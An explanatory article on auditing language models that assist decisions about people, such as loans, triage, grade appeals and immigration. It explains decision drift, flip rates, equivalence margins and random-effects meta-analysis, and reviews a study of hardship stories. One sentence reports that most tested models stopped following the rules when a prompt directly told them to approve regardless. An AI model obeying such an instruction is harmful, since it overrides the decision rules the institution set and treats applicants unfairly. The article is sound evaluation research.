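# Why robustness findings from one decision domain may not carry over to another

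## What invariance means and how it is measured

Institutions increasingly use language models to help make decisions about people. The models sort consumer complaints, screen job applicants, suggest which patients a hospital should treat first and recommend whether a lender should approve a loan. The files they process contain many details that should not affect the decision, such as an applicant's name, the tone of a letter or an account of personal misfortune. A model is invariant to such a detail if its decision stays the same when only that detail changes. Researchers test for invariance with audits, in which they send a model matched cases that differ in one detail and compare its decisions.

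Most audits draw their cases from a few decision domains (the institutional areas to which decisions belong), usually lending, medical triage, hiring or schooling. Institutions in other domains may want to use the results. Suppose a bank audits a model on loan files and finds that hardship stories do not change the model's decisions. An immigration office is considering the same model for residence applications, which often contain hardship stories too. Whether the office can rely on the model to ignore them depends largely on what the bank measured and on whether a hardship story is irrelevant in an immigration file.

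### One applicant, three files

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026), a study of emotional stories in institutional decisions, includes a simple case that illustrates the definitions. An applicant wants to refinance a mortgage. The lender requires a credit score of at least 680, debt payments of no more than 40% of income, and a stated income within 5% of the figure in the tax documents. The applicant meets the debt and income rules but has a credit score of 672, so the correct decision is to deny the application.

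An auditor prepares three versions of this file:

- The hardship version adds a vivid account of insecure housing and personal danger.
- The neutral version adds a passage of about the same length on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden.
- The changed-score version raises the credit score to 700, which makes approval the correct decision.

The neutral passage controls for length, because a longer prompt can change a model's output regardless of content. An auditor who compared the hardship file with a file that had no added text could not separate the effect of the emotion from the effect of the length.

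A prompt consists of x, the facts that the rules make relevant, and n, the added text. Most models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so M(x, n) denotes the probabilities that a model M gives to each decision. Invariance means that M(x, n₀) = M(x, n₁) for any two irrelevant texts n₀ and n₁. For example, if x is the file with the score of 672, n₀ is the botanical garden and n₁ is the hardship story, an invariant model that approves 2% of the time with the garden must also approve 2% of the time with the story. A model that wrongly approved this applicant on every run would also be invariant, because the definition does not require the decision to be correct.

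Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, state the principle for single decisions instead of probabilities. The decision on a file must stay the same after any edit that changes only irrelevant features. The two definitions agree for a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but they can differ for other models. For example, a model that approved at random half the time, whatever the added text, would have the same approval probability for both versions of a file but give different decisions in half of all pairs.

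### Decision drift and flip rate

Auditors therefore use two measures. Decision drift is the approval rate with the irrelevant content minus the approval rate with the neutral control, in percentage points. If a model approves the 672 applicant in 4 of 100 runs with the hardship story and in 1 of 100 with the neutral text, the drift is +3 points. The flip rate is the share of matched pairs in which the decision changes in either direction. If u is the share of pairs that go from denial to approval when the story replaces the neutral text, and d is the share that go from approval to denial, then drift is u − d and the flip rate is u + d.

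Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the subtraction. In the invented figures below, three models each decide on 100 mortgage applicants, once with a neutral text and once with a hardship story.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved with both texts | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Denied with both texts | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Denied with neutral text, approved with story | 0 | 20 | 20 |
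| Approved with neutral text, denied with story | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Approval rate, neutral text | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate, hardship story | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Decision drift | 0 points | 0 points | +20 points |
| Flip rate | 0% | 40% | 20% |

An auditor who looked only at approval rates would rate Models A and B the same, although Model B gives 40 applicants a different answer depending on the text. Model B also has twice the flip rate of Model C, the only one of the three that favours applicants with a story.

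Real audits produce milder versions of this pattern. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite US consumers' financial complaints in 36 styles suggesting different ages, places, levels of education and social positions, with instructions to keep every fact. Three decision systems then chose a remedy for each version. The rate of monetary remedies never differed by more than half a percentage point between groups, but two versions of the same complaint received different monetary decisions 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Average accuracy can also hide such differences. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which compares models' answers to paraphrased questions, reports mismatches as high as 23% when overall accuracy did not change.

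A model's decision can flip for reasons other than the detail under test. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen invented patient cases through a clinical model ten times each without changing a word. The model's action differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, an output for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Basu and Chakraborty estimated a similar baseline by changing only punctuation or a single synonym, and got about 5%.

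This background noise limits what an auditor can conclude from a flip rate. If a model approves a file with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Suppose the model approves the 672 applicant with probability 0.10 when the text is neutral and 0.20 when it is a hardship story. Two neutral runs disagree 18% of the time and two hardship runs 32%, which averages 25%. A neutral run and a hardship run disagree 26% of the time (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20). The story doubles the applicant's chance of approval but raises the flip rate only one percentage point above the average noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this increase is always the square of the shift in probability, here 0.10² = 0.01. A flip rate no higher than the noise is therefore weak evidence of invariance. Drift, here +10 points, would reveal the effect if most applicants moved the same way,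 but it would miss effects that ran in opposite directions for different applicants. An audit needs both measures and repeated runs of identical files.

Flip rates also depend on how close the cases are to the decision boundary, the point where a model's choice changes. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) measures how facts about people, such as caring for a relative, affect a model's choice between two candidates in medical allocation. One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had the largest average shift in probability for caregivers but flipped only 19% of the time, because in some cases the candidate started too far below even odds for the shift to change the choice. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied how models respond when a user disputes their answer. They also found that effects on flips were several times larger near a model's decision boundary.

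If the bank's test files were mostly clear approvals and denials, and the immigration office's were mostly close calls, the same tendency towards leniency would produce few flips at the bank and many at the office. The noise may differ too, as it did between intensive care and drug caution within a single model. Raw flip rates from two domains are therefore not directly comparable until someone has measured how close the cases are and how much noise there is in each domain.

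### Positive controls and equivalence margins

A model that denied every mortgage would show no drift and no flips, so testing for invariance also requires a positive control, which is a change to a relevant fact that should alter the decision. The changed-score file is such a control, because the model should approve when the score rises from 672 to 700. Priest's controls included adding a documented bank error with a dollar loss to a complaint, or recasting the problem as the customer's own mistake. The three systems responded between 49 and 387 times more strongly to changes of this kind than to writing style. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable test with clinical dilemmas. Rewording a case produced average flip rates below 9%, which were not statistically distinguishable from the 3% for unchanged cases, but reversing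 what the patient wanted raised the rate sharply.

A positive control tests only whether a model reacts properly to the facts that the control changes. A model that reacts properly to a credit score may still be unable to apply a residence requirement, so the immigration office would need its own controls.

No finite test can show that a drift is exactly zero. Reporting "no significant difference", the common shortcut, is not enough, because the effect may be tiny or the test may have been too small or too noisy to find it. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing instead, a method long used in drug regulation and explained for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017). The researcher first sets an equivalence margin, the largest shift that will count as practically zero, and then tries to reject both the hypothesis that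 the true effect lies above the margin's upper limit and the hypothesis that it lies below the lower one. Rejecting both at the 5% level is equivalent to finding that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

Three invented results for mortgage files show how the test works with the margin Chun and Elkins chose, ±3 points. A drift of +1 with an interval from −1 to +2.5 passes. A drift of +1 with an interval from −6 to +8 does not pass, and the result is inconclusive. A drift of +1.5 with an interval from +1 to +2 passes even though it is distinguishable from zero, because an effect can be real but too small to matter.

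A researcher has to set the equivalence margin before seeing the data, because afterward it is always possible to find one wide enough for the result to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of models that grade text, reports the smallest margin each of its null results would satisfy and calls these figures exclusion bounds. They rule out effects of at least that size but don't establish that smaller ones are negligible. Priest chose equivalence bounds after seeing the main results, and so treats them as descriptive benchmarks.

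A margin set for one domain does not automatically apply in another, even when the model is the same. Tomek and colleagues tie the choice of margin to the consequences of acting on the result. Chun and Elkins justified ±3 points by the tolerances of lending, emergency triage and grading. In an office that handled 100,000 applications with hardship stories a year, a drift of 3 points would amount to 3,000 decisions. The tolerances used in lending cannot establish whether that is negligible when the decision is a deportation.

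### Four meanings of "it carries over"

When someone says that the bank's finding carries over to immigration, they may be making any of four claims:

- The average drift is the same size in both domains.
- The drift has the same sign, so that hardship stories make models more lenient in both, or harsher in both.
- Models keep the same ranking, so that the least affected model in lending is also the least affected in immigration.
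- The drift in immigration stays within the equivalence margin, as it did in lending.

One of these claims can hold while another fails. If three models drift by +0.5, +1 and +1.5 points in lending and by +1.5, +1 and +0.5 in immigration, the average, the sign and the margin of ±3 all carry over, but the ranking reverses. If a model drifts by +1 point in lending and +5 in immigration, only the sign carries over. If it drifts by +1 and −1, it stays within the margin, but the sign changes.

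Which claim matters depends on the use. An office that picks a supplier from the bank's league table relies on the ranking, and rankings may be unreliable even within one domain. Huang and Zhang tested eleven models with two kinds of pushback, one in which the user asserted the opposite answer and one in which the user only challenged the model's answer, and the two produced almost unrelated rankings. A researcher with a theory that emotional appeals make models lenient mainly needs the sign, while an office that wants to subtract a known bias needs the size. An office that simply wants to leave hardship stories in the file needs to establish the claim about the margin, along with an acceptable flip rate. When every drift is close to zero, signs and rankings mostly reflect noise, so agreement between domains on either is not very informative.

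An average over tested domains does not settle the claim about the margin for an untested domain. The likely range for an untested domain, called the prediction interval, is generally wider than the range for the average.

### What differs between two domains

The labels "lending" and "immigration" each cover many features. The mortgage decision uses a numerical cut-off, while an immigration officer may have to judge whether an applicant is of good character. The rules come from different bodies and allow different exceptions. The applicants differ in nationality, language and income, and the stakes and the vocabulary of the files differ too. Test designs also vary. In Basu and Chakraborty's collection of cases from ten domains, a loan is approved or denied, while an example from criminal justice offers a diversion programme, probation or prison, which gives the model more ways to change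 its answer.

Suppose the bank finds no drift on its mortgage files and the immigration office finds +6 points on its own. The comparison shows that something in the bundle matters, but not which part. The model may be more easily swayed when a rule calls for judgement, in which case a loan officer with discretion would see the same drift. Or the cause may be the subject of immigration itself, in which case even a rule that counted days of residence would not prevent the drift.

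To tell these explanations apart, an auditor has to vary the features one at a time. Starting from the 672 file, the auditor can keep the numerical cut-off and the near miss but replace the credit score with days of residence, so that an applicant has 672 days and the rule requires 680. If the drift stays near zero, the vocabulary of immigration is not enough to produce it. The auditor can then keep the immigration setting and replace the day count with a requirement of "sufficient ties to the country". If drift appears only at this step, that suggests the change of rule produced it.

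### Who decides what is irrelevant

The definition of invariance assumes that someone has already divided the file into relevant facts x and irrelevant text n. No statistical procedure makes that division. Priest made it before the main analysis, as an explicit normative choice. Vocabulary, grammar and politeness counted as irrelevant to a complaint, the evidence cited and the severity of the harm counted as relevant, and the order of the account mattered only for procedure. Other choices are easier to dispute. Basu and Chakraborty treat the source of a claim as irrelevant, so a model should give the same investment advice whether a leading bank's top analyst or a retail investor's blog recommends the share. Many investors would object that an analyst's record is evidence.

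In Chun and Elkins's mortgage case, the lender's rule makes hardship narratives inadmissible and confines the decision to quantitative criteria. Chun and Elkins also wrote the narratives to contain no information about the applicant's finances. Real letters can contain such information. For example, an applicant who describes losing a job tells the lender something about their income.

Immigration law often divides the file differently. An asylum seeker's account of persecution may be harrowing, but it is also the substance of the claim. US law lets some applicants who would otherwise be refused seek a waiver based on extreme hardship to a close relative. For this reason, Chun and Elkins left rules that rely heavily on waivers out of their immigration scenarios, and warn that insensitivity to emotional content may be undesirable in asylum cases. In a waiver application, the hardship account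 belongs to x, so removing it is a positive control. A model that reached the same decision with and without it, as the bank wanted for the 672 applicant, could be ignoring the evidence on which the decision should legally depend.

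## Emotional stories in medical, financial, academic and immigration decisions

Chun and Elkins tested hardship stories in lending, emergency triage and university grade appeals, then repeated the test with immigration rules. Average drift was close to zero in the first three domains and small in immigration. But one of the eight models showed no drift in the first three domains and substantial drift in immigration.

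### Nine cases and 162 prompts

The main test has nine cases, three in each domain. Each case gives the model a role, such as loan underwriter, along with a few numbered rules and the facts needed to apply them. In triage, for example, a nurse must give priority to a patient whose blood oxygen is below 92%, whose heart rate is above 120 or below 50, or who is unresponsive or newly confused. A student who appeals a grade more than 24 hours after the deadline needs outside verification, such as a medical note. Chun and Elkins independently worked out the correct decisions and agreed on all nine.

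For each case, the table shows the deciding fact and the average drift that the stories produced across the eight models. In triage, drift is the share of answers that gave the patient priority.

| Case | Decisive fact | Correct decision | Drift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late exam | No documentation | Deny | 0.0 |
| Missing final assignment | Only a roommate's letter | Deny | 0.0 |
| Failed upload | System log confirms the failure | Approve | −1.6 |
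| Mortgage | Credit score 672, minimum 680 | Deny | +0.4 |
| Small-business loan | Debt payments 45.2% of income, maximum 40% | Deny | +0.4 |
| Refinancing | All criteria met | Approve | 0.0 |
| Breathing complaint | Oxygen 96%, heart rate 88 | Wait | −3.1 |
| General malaise | Oxygen 98%, heart rate 75 | Wait | 0.0 |
| Clear distress | Oxygen 89% | Prioritise | +0.1 |

The stories had three levels of emotional intensity, each written once in polished prose and once in fragments. Every story had a neutral counterpart within 10% of its length and a counterpart with a changed fact, which served as the positive control. This gave 18 versions of each case and 162 prompts in total. In the most intense polished story, the writer describes weeks of anxiety, asks for an exception and is "pleading for your compassion". The fragmentary version begins "Please help. Very bad time."

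The neutral texts included weather reports, baseball scores and polite remarks about procedure. One of the polite texts asks the officer to judge the case strictly by the rules, so it is not entirely neutral. This flaw probably does not explain the absence of drift, because if models responded to such requests, they would approve more cases after a plea for an exception and fewer after a request for strictness, making the drift look larger.

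The prompts gave the models a lot of help in ignoring the stories. They told each model to consider only admissible facts, and the rules in every domain made hardship stories or subjective distress inadmissible. The model had to return its decision in a fixed format, with separate fields for the rules it applied, the facts it used and the inadmissible content it ignored.

Four of the eight models were commercial (GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4.1 Fast), and four were open models that anyone can download (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-32B). The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Chun and Elkins ran each prompt 20 times with moderate randomness in the output. They report 16,564 valid responses. Their estimates of drift by model use 14,618 of these and exclude the 1,946 positive controls.

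### Drift in the first three domains

Overall drift was −0.1 points. The 95% interval, −1.7 to +1.4, lies well inside the equivalence margin of ±3. Drift was −0.5 in the academic cases, +0.3 in the financial cases and −0.8 in the medical cases. More intense stories did not have larger effects. Drift was −0.1 at the lowest intensity, +0.6 at the middle and −0.6 at the highest.

A story cannot make a model more lenient towards an applicant it already approves. Leniency could therefore appear only in the six cases where the correct decision was to deny or wait, and an average over all nine cases could hide it. Drift in those six cases ranged from −3.1 to +0.4, so there is no sign of leniency. The medical average comes almost entirely from the breathing complaint, where the models gave priority slightly less often after reading the story. The estimate for that case is just outside the margin,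 although its interval includes zero.

Chun and Elkins also compared the hypothesis that stories have no effect with the hypothesis that they have effects about as large as those found in people. The results were about 19 times as probable under the first. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, ranged from 6 to 63 depending on how large an effect the second hypothesis assumed. It is strong evidence against effects as large as those in people, but much weaker evidence against a shift of one or two points.

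The results for individual models are less certain than the average. Chun and Elkins treat all eight models as practically unaffected because each model's interval lies within the margin or overlaps it. But an equivalence test requires the whole interval to lie within the margin, and Mistral-7B's interval, from −4.5 to −0.5, extends beyond it. Mistral-7B's result is also hard to interpret because 134 of its answers in the neutral condition were missing or invalid, compared with 71 of its answers to stories. Chun and Elkins calculate that this imbalance could have moved the estimate by as much as 5.8 points.

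The other seven intervals fit within the margin, but they depend on how they are calculated. Claude Haiku 4.5's interval runs from −1.9 to +1.5 in the analysis by model, but from −4.5 to +3.7 in the analysis by training method, where it is the only member of its group. The wider interval is close to what a standard formula gives for about 960 independent answers in each condition, and the model would not pass if that interval were used.

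The decision changed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs, a flip rate of 2.9%. The story version was more favourable in 88 of these pairs and less favourable in 106. Chun and Elkins attribute the flips to the randomness of the output, but a second run makes that explanation less convincing. They tested six models with the randomness setting at zero and again found a drift of −0.1 points (−2.3 to +2.1), but the flip rate was 6.3%. They note that the mix of models was different. Still, random sampling can hardly account for most flips at that setting, so the added text probably did change some decisions, in both directions. Emotion may not have been the cause, because two versions that differed only in their weather reports might produce just as many flips.

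In the positive controls, where Chun and Elkins changed a relevant fact, the models responded correctly in 82.2% of trials. The rate ranged from 66.4% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 94.8% for DeepSeek V3. Four of the financial and medical cases had rates between 97% and 100%. The rate was only 44.1% in the late-exam case and 55.3% in the failed-upload case, both of which required the model to judge whether a student's documents were good enough. The zero drift in the late-exam case is therefore weak evidence of invariance. The evidence for lending is stronger, because the models changed their lending decisions when the relevant facts changed.

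### Removing the help

An immigration office's prompts might be less protective than those in the main test, even if a bank's are not. Chun and Elkins therefore removed the protections in two further experiments, using stories of middle intensity. In the first, they varied how the prompt labelled the story and whether it told the model to ignore the story. In the second, they deleted the rules that made stories inadmissible, moved the story from its own block into the list of facts, or did both.

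| Prompt | Drift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Story labelled inadmissible, with an instruction to ignore it | −0.4 | −4.1 to +3.4 |
| Story labelled "additional context", with an instruction to follow facts and rules | −1.1 | −4.7 to +2.5 |
| Story labelled "applicant statement", with no instruction | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
| Inadmissibility rule kept, story in its own block | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.6 |
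| Inadmissibility rule removed, story in its own block | −0.3 | −3.8 to +3.1 |
| Inadmissibility rule kept, story among the facts | +1.1 | −2.5 to +4.8 |
| Inadmissibility rule removed, story among the facts | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |

The story's placement affected drift more than the rule did. Moving the story in among the facts raised drift by an average of 2.3 points (1.9 with the rule and 2.7 without it), while removing the rule raised it by an average of 0.9. Chun and Elkins regard both effects as negligible and conclude that the models don't need the rule or the separation of story from facts.

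The data do not fully support that conclusion. All seven intervals include zero, but they also extend beyond the ±3 margin, so each result is inconclusive by the standard that the main result meets. Chun and Elkins describe the +2.4 in the last row as within the margin, but its interval extends beyond the margin and is compatible with a drift of 5 points towards leniency. The estimates also rise in the direction one would expect if the protections contributed to the robustness.

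The last row also still differs from a real application because the story, though placed among the facts, had its own labelled field, whereas real letters can mix story and fact. *Framing Matters* (2026) describes a benchmark that keeps the facts of a case constant and varies how the text presents them, including how vivid the narration is. It reports a quite different result, high susceptibility to framing in decisions of the kind made in legal reasoning. The results may disagree because a model can ignore a separate story more easily than it can ignore the framing of its only account of the facts.

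The drift stayed close to zero in several other checks, though again with wide intervals. It was −0.1 points when the answer format was reduced to the decision and the rules, and −0.8 when models could answer in ordinary prose. It averaged −1.4 for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, two models that reason at length before answering, but with only 581 valid answers the interval runs from −9.3 to +6.5.

These checks show that the models detected the stories. Emotional terms such as "hardship" appeared in the list of ignored content in 53.9% of answers to the story versions, compared with 4.8% for the neutral versions. DeepSeek R1 writes out its reasoning, and in every story case that reasoning dismissed the story as irrelevant before applying the rules. Written reasoning doesn't fully show what determines a model's output, but here it is consistent with the decisions.

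Chun and Elkins also looked for more persuasive stories by having another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 27 texts that maximised emotion, hinted at evidence or invoked authority and social pressure. These produced a drift of +0.6 points, with an interval from −3.6 to +4.8. The reported flip rate of 43.2% may be an artefact of how the analysis paired the answers, rather than the sign of severe instability it would ordinarily be. With an approval rate of about a third, as in the main test, two answers drawn from unrelated cases would differ about 45% of the time. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about flips, and its drift interval is too wide to establish equivalence.

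Most of the same models stopped following the rules when a prompt directly told them to approve regardless, so the earlier findings don't show general resistance to manipulation.

### The comparison with people

Chun and Elkins call their result a paradox partly because people do respond to irrelevant framing. They measure framing effects with Cohen's h, the distance between two proportions, calculated as h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. They put human framing effects at 0.3 to 0.8. From an approval rate of 35%, about the rate in the main test, an h of 0.3 would raise approvals to about 50%, and an h of 0.8 to about 74%. The models' h was 0.003, which Chun and Elkins describe as roughly a hundred times smaller.

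The hundredfold figure is sensitive to small errors because it comes from dividing by an estimate that is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and such a ratio can become almost arbitrarily large. If the true drift were +1.4 points, the upper end of the interval, h would be about 0.03 and the gap at the lower end of the human range would be tenfold.

A bigger difficulty is that no people decided the nine cases. The human figures come from earlier research on other tasks, some of which involved no emotional stories. The largest effect is from a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people chose between responses to a disease outbreak. When the options described lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome, but only 22% did so when equivalent options described deaths. The experiment shows that wording can change how people see the same outcomes, but it did not test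 how a loan officer responds to a letter about insecure housing.

Chun and Elkins also draw on Piñon and Gambara's *A meta-analytic review of framming effect* (2005) but misreport its results. They list 230 studies with an average effect of 0.31 on a related scale, Cohen's d. Piñon and Gambara combined 151 estimates from 51 studies and found average effects of 0.437, 0.260 and 0.444 for three types of framing. The correction makes little difference to the broad claim, since two of the three averages are larger than the one Chun and Elkins used.

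They regard research on jurors as the closest parallel, because judges instruct jurors to disregard certain evidence much as the prompts instruct the models. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that inadmissible evidence reliably affected verdicts and that an instruction to ignore it did not remove the effect. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O’Hara, 2024) likewise describes jurors who hear such evidence as more likely to convict, even when the admissible evidence is the same.

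Inadmissible evidence often bears on guilt. A juror who hears an illegally recorded confession learns something about what happened, and the law forbids its use because of how it was obtained. A mortgage applicant's hardship story has no such bearing on the lending decision, so it may be much easier to set aside.

In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024) asked 1,432 people in the United States to decide a deliberately ambiguous criminal case. Evidence from an unauthorised wiretap strongly increased guilty verdicts, and four kinds of instruction or incentive reduced the effect without eliminating it. Learning of a previous conviction never significantly increased guilty verdicts, although the researchers had expected a strong bias and repeated the test several times. The effect of irrelevant information on people depends heavily on its content, so there is evidently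 no single human effect to compare a model's drift with.

Studies of sympathy are closer to the hardship stories. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) gave judges hypothetical cases on subjects including illegal immigration, medical marijuana and credit card debt. They concluded that judges' feelings about the people before them influence their rulings, although judges commonly deny it. Chen and Loecher studied real decisions in *Mood and the Malleability of Moral Reasoning* and found that US immigration judges denied an additional 1.4% of asylum petitions on the day after their city's football team lost. This effect is far below the range Chun and Elkins cite for people, but it concerns the judge's mood rather than the applicant's story.

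Comparing people and models directly requires giving both the same case, as *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) did. Posner and Saran repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, this time using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried changing the prompts to make the model respond more like the judges, but this did not work.

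Law students in the same experiment responded much as GPT-4o did, so whether the model seems unusually indifferent to sympathy depends on whether it is compared with students or judges. The judges' response may also have been modest. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture by Posner, describes the defendant's attributes as influencing the judges "at the margins".

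This research makes it plausible that models are less responsive to sympathy than many human decision-makers when the rules are explicit. That would matter to an immigration office choosing between a model and its own officers, but it would not show that the model's drift is acceptable. The office would still need to give both the same immigration files to measure the difference.

### Five immigration cases

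After reviewers raised concerns about the benchmark's range, Chun and Elkins added five cases from US immigration law. They chose rules with definite thresholds, screened out those that rely heavily on waivers, and had the cases legally reviewed. They tested the same eight models as before, except that a later version of DeepSeek V3 replaced the original. The extension produced 14,183 valid responses, including positive controls, and the estimates of drift use 9,449 of them.

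| Case | Rule | Drift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family sponsorship | Sponsor's income at least 125% of the poverty guideline | +0.9 | −0.2 to +2.0 |
| Asylum deadline | Application within 365 days | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |
| Naturalization | At least 913 days physically present in the country | +2.1 | +0.9 to +3.2 |
| Temporary Protected Status | Registration before the window closes | +0.5 | 0.0 to +1.5 |
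| Skilled-worker visa (H-1B) | Salary at or above the required wage | +0.3 | −0.6 to 0.0 |
| All five | | +0.8 | +0.4 to +1.1 |

The overall interval excludes zero, so the stories made the models slightly more lenient. It also lies entirely within the ±3 margin that Chun and Elkins set in advance, and they describe the effect as detectable but practically small. The naturalization case is less clear because its interval extends just beyond the margin. The interval for the visa case does not contain its estimate, which suggests a reporting error.

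The asylum case contained the most extreme stories in the study, with accounts of torture and persecution, and produced no shift in any model. Chun and Elkins take this as evidence that models remain robust under the greatest emotional pressure. However, the models only had to check a filing date, not decide whether the applicant had a well-founded fear of persecution. The study's deadline was also stricter than actual US law, which allows exceptions for extraordinary circumstances, and these can include the effects of past persecution. The result shows that a horrifying story need not affect a simple comparison of dates, but it provides little information about the rest of an asylum decision.

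The breakdown by model changes the picture considerably.

| Model | Drift, first three domains | Drift, immigration | Immigration positive controls passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | +1.1 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | +0.7 | 0.0 | 80.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +1.1 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.6 | 0.0 | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.8 | 0.0 | 80.0% |
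| Llama-3-8B | 0.0 | +6.1 | 45.4% |
| Mistral-7B | −2.6 | −0.2 | 40.5% |

Llama-3-8B accounts for practically the whole effect. If all eight models have equal weight, an average drift of +0.8 means a total of 6.4 points. Llama-3-8B contributes 6.1, leaving 0.3 for the other seven, or about 0.04 each. (The individual figures in the table give −0.03 because of rounding.) The average is therefore not typical of any of the models, since seven had essentially no drift and Llama-3-8B's drift was about twice the margin.

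The same arithmetic applies to the naturalization case, where the average drift was +2.1. If the other seven models contributed nothing to that average, Llama-3-8B's drift was about 8 × 2.1, or 17 points. An office that used this model to check days of residence would approve applicants who told a moving story much more often than applicants with the same record who did not. The average across models does not show a difference this large.

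Llama-3-8B's invariance did not carry over to immigration. Its drift in the first three domains was 0.0, with an interval from −2.7 to +2.7, which passes the equivalence test. In immigration, its interval runs from +3.2 to +8.7, entirely outside the margin. An office that had used the earlier results to pick the model with the smallest drift would have picked Llama-3-8B, which performed worst on immigration files. For six of the other models, the finding of practically no drift carried over to these five rules. Mistral-7B had not clearly passed the equivalence test in the first three domains.

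Immigration as a subject may not have caused the change. Llama-3-8B passed fewer than half of the immigration positive controls, so it often failed to apply the rules even when a decisive fact changed. A model that cannot reliably determine whether a number of days meets a threshold may be close to undecided, so a small influence can tip its decision. A lending rule that the model found equally difficult might have produced the same drift. Llama-3-8B had already differed from the other open models in the first three domains, agreeing with them on only 71% to 73% of decisions, while they agreed with one another on at least 97%.

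Difficulty with the rules cannot fully explain the drift, because Mistral-7B passed even fewer controls and barely drifted. A high overall pass rate is also not enough to validate every case. GPT-5 Mini and Llama-3.3-70B each passed exactly 80% of controls, the same rate a model would get if it failed every control in one of the five cases and passed all the others.

### How far the findings reach

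Chun and Elkins interpret their results as evidence that models can process a story without letting it affect a decision when explicit rules determine the answer. They say this robustness depends on the structure of the task and is "not a universal immunity to manipulation", and they consider the immigration results broadly supportive. They also warn that emotional stories are harder to separate from evidence in areas of law with many exceptions.

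The evidence supports this reading best for capable models that apply simple thresholds to facts they are given. It offers less support for the study's suggestion that organisations can consider cheaper open models without giving up robustness. Chun and Elkins base that advice on the first three domains, where commercial and open models had similar average drift. In immigration, the larger Llama model met the same standard but the smaller one did not.

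The test cases were also much simpler than real ones. Chun and Elkins invented every case and wrote them all in English. Each model read a single prompt, whereas a real applicant may write several letters or reply to a refusal. No independent readers rated how moving the stories were. Almost all the cases had one clearly correct answer. Chun and Elkins also tried three ambiguous cases, and one of these, a grade appeal that called for judgement, gave a larger but very uncertain shift.

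Developers have released newer models since the main run on February 9, 2026, and the results for Llama-3-8B are a reason not to assume that these will behave like the models in the study. The main run cost $5.35 in fees, so repeating the test is cheap. An immigration office would spend most of its money on writing realistic cases and having lawyers confirm which parts of each file are irrelevant.

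## What an average over a few domains says about an untested one

Chun and Elkins report an overall drift of −0.1 points, averaged over nine cases in lending, triage and grading. The 95% interval, −1.7 to +1.4, describes how far that average might move if they collected fresh answers to the same cases. An office that makes another kind of decision needs a range for the drift in its own untested domain. That range depends on how much drift varies between domains, and three domains provide little information about that variation.

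Researchers who combine medical trials face a similar problem, because a treatment may work better in some hospitals than in others. Their meta-analysis methods also work for audits, with domains, scenarios or models in place of hospitals.

### Fixed and random effects

Suppose an audit finds drifts of 0, +1 and +5 points in three domains, each with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 1 point. A fixed-effect average assumes that the true drift is the same in all three domains and that the estimates differ only by chance. It gives each estimate yᵢ a weight wᵢ = 1/sᵢ², where sᵢ is its standard error, so that precise estimates count for more:

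fixed-effect average = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, with standard error 1/√Σwᵢ

In the example, the average is +2 and its 95% interval runs from +0.9 to +3.1. A statistic called Q tests whether a single true drift is plausible:

Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − average)²

If the estimates differ only by chance, Q should be close to its degrees of freedom, k − 1 for k estimates. Here Q is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, with 2 degrees of freedom. Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in a thousand audits, so the domains almost certainly differ.

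A random-effects average allows for such differences. It treats the true drifts as draws from a population with variance τ² (tau-squared), which a common method estimates from the excess in Q:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / C, where C = Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ

In the example, C is 2 and τ² is 6, so the true drifts typically lie about 2.4 points from their mean. Adding τ² to each sampling variance widens the interval for the average, which now runs from −1.0 to +5.0.

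The related statistic I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q is the share of the variation between estimates that exceeds sampling error, here 86%. (If Q is below k − 1, both τ² and I² are set to zero.) I² depends on how precise the estimates are, so it does not show whether the variation is large enough to matter. If true drifts have a standard deviation of half a point, I² is 20% when each estimate has a standard error of 1 point and 96% when it has a standard error of 0.1. An office deciding whether to rely on an audit needs τ, which measures the variation in percentage points.

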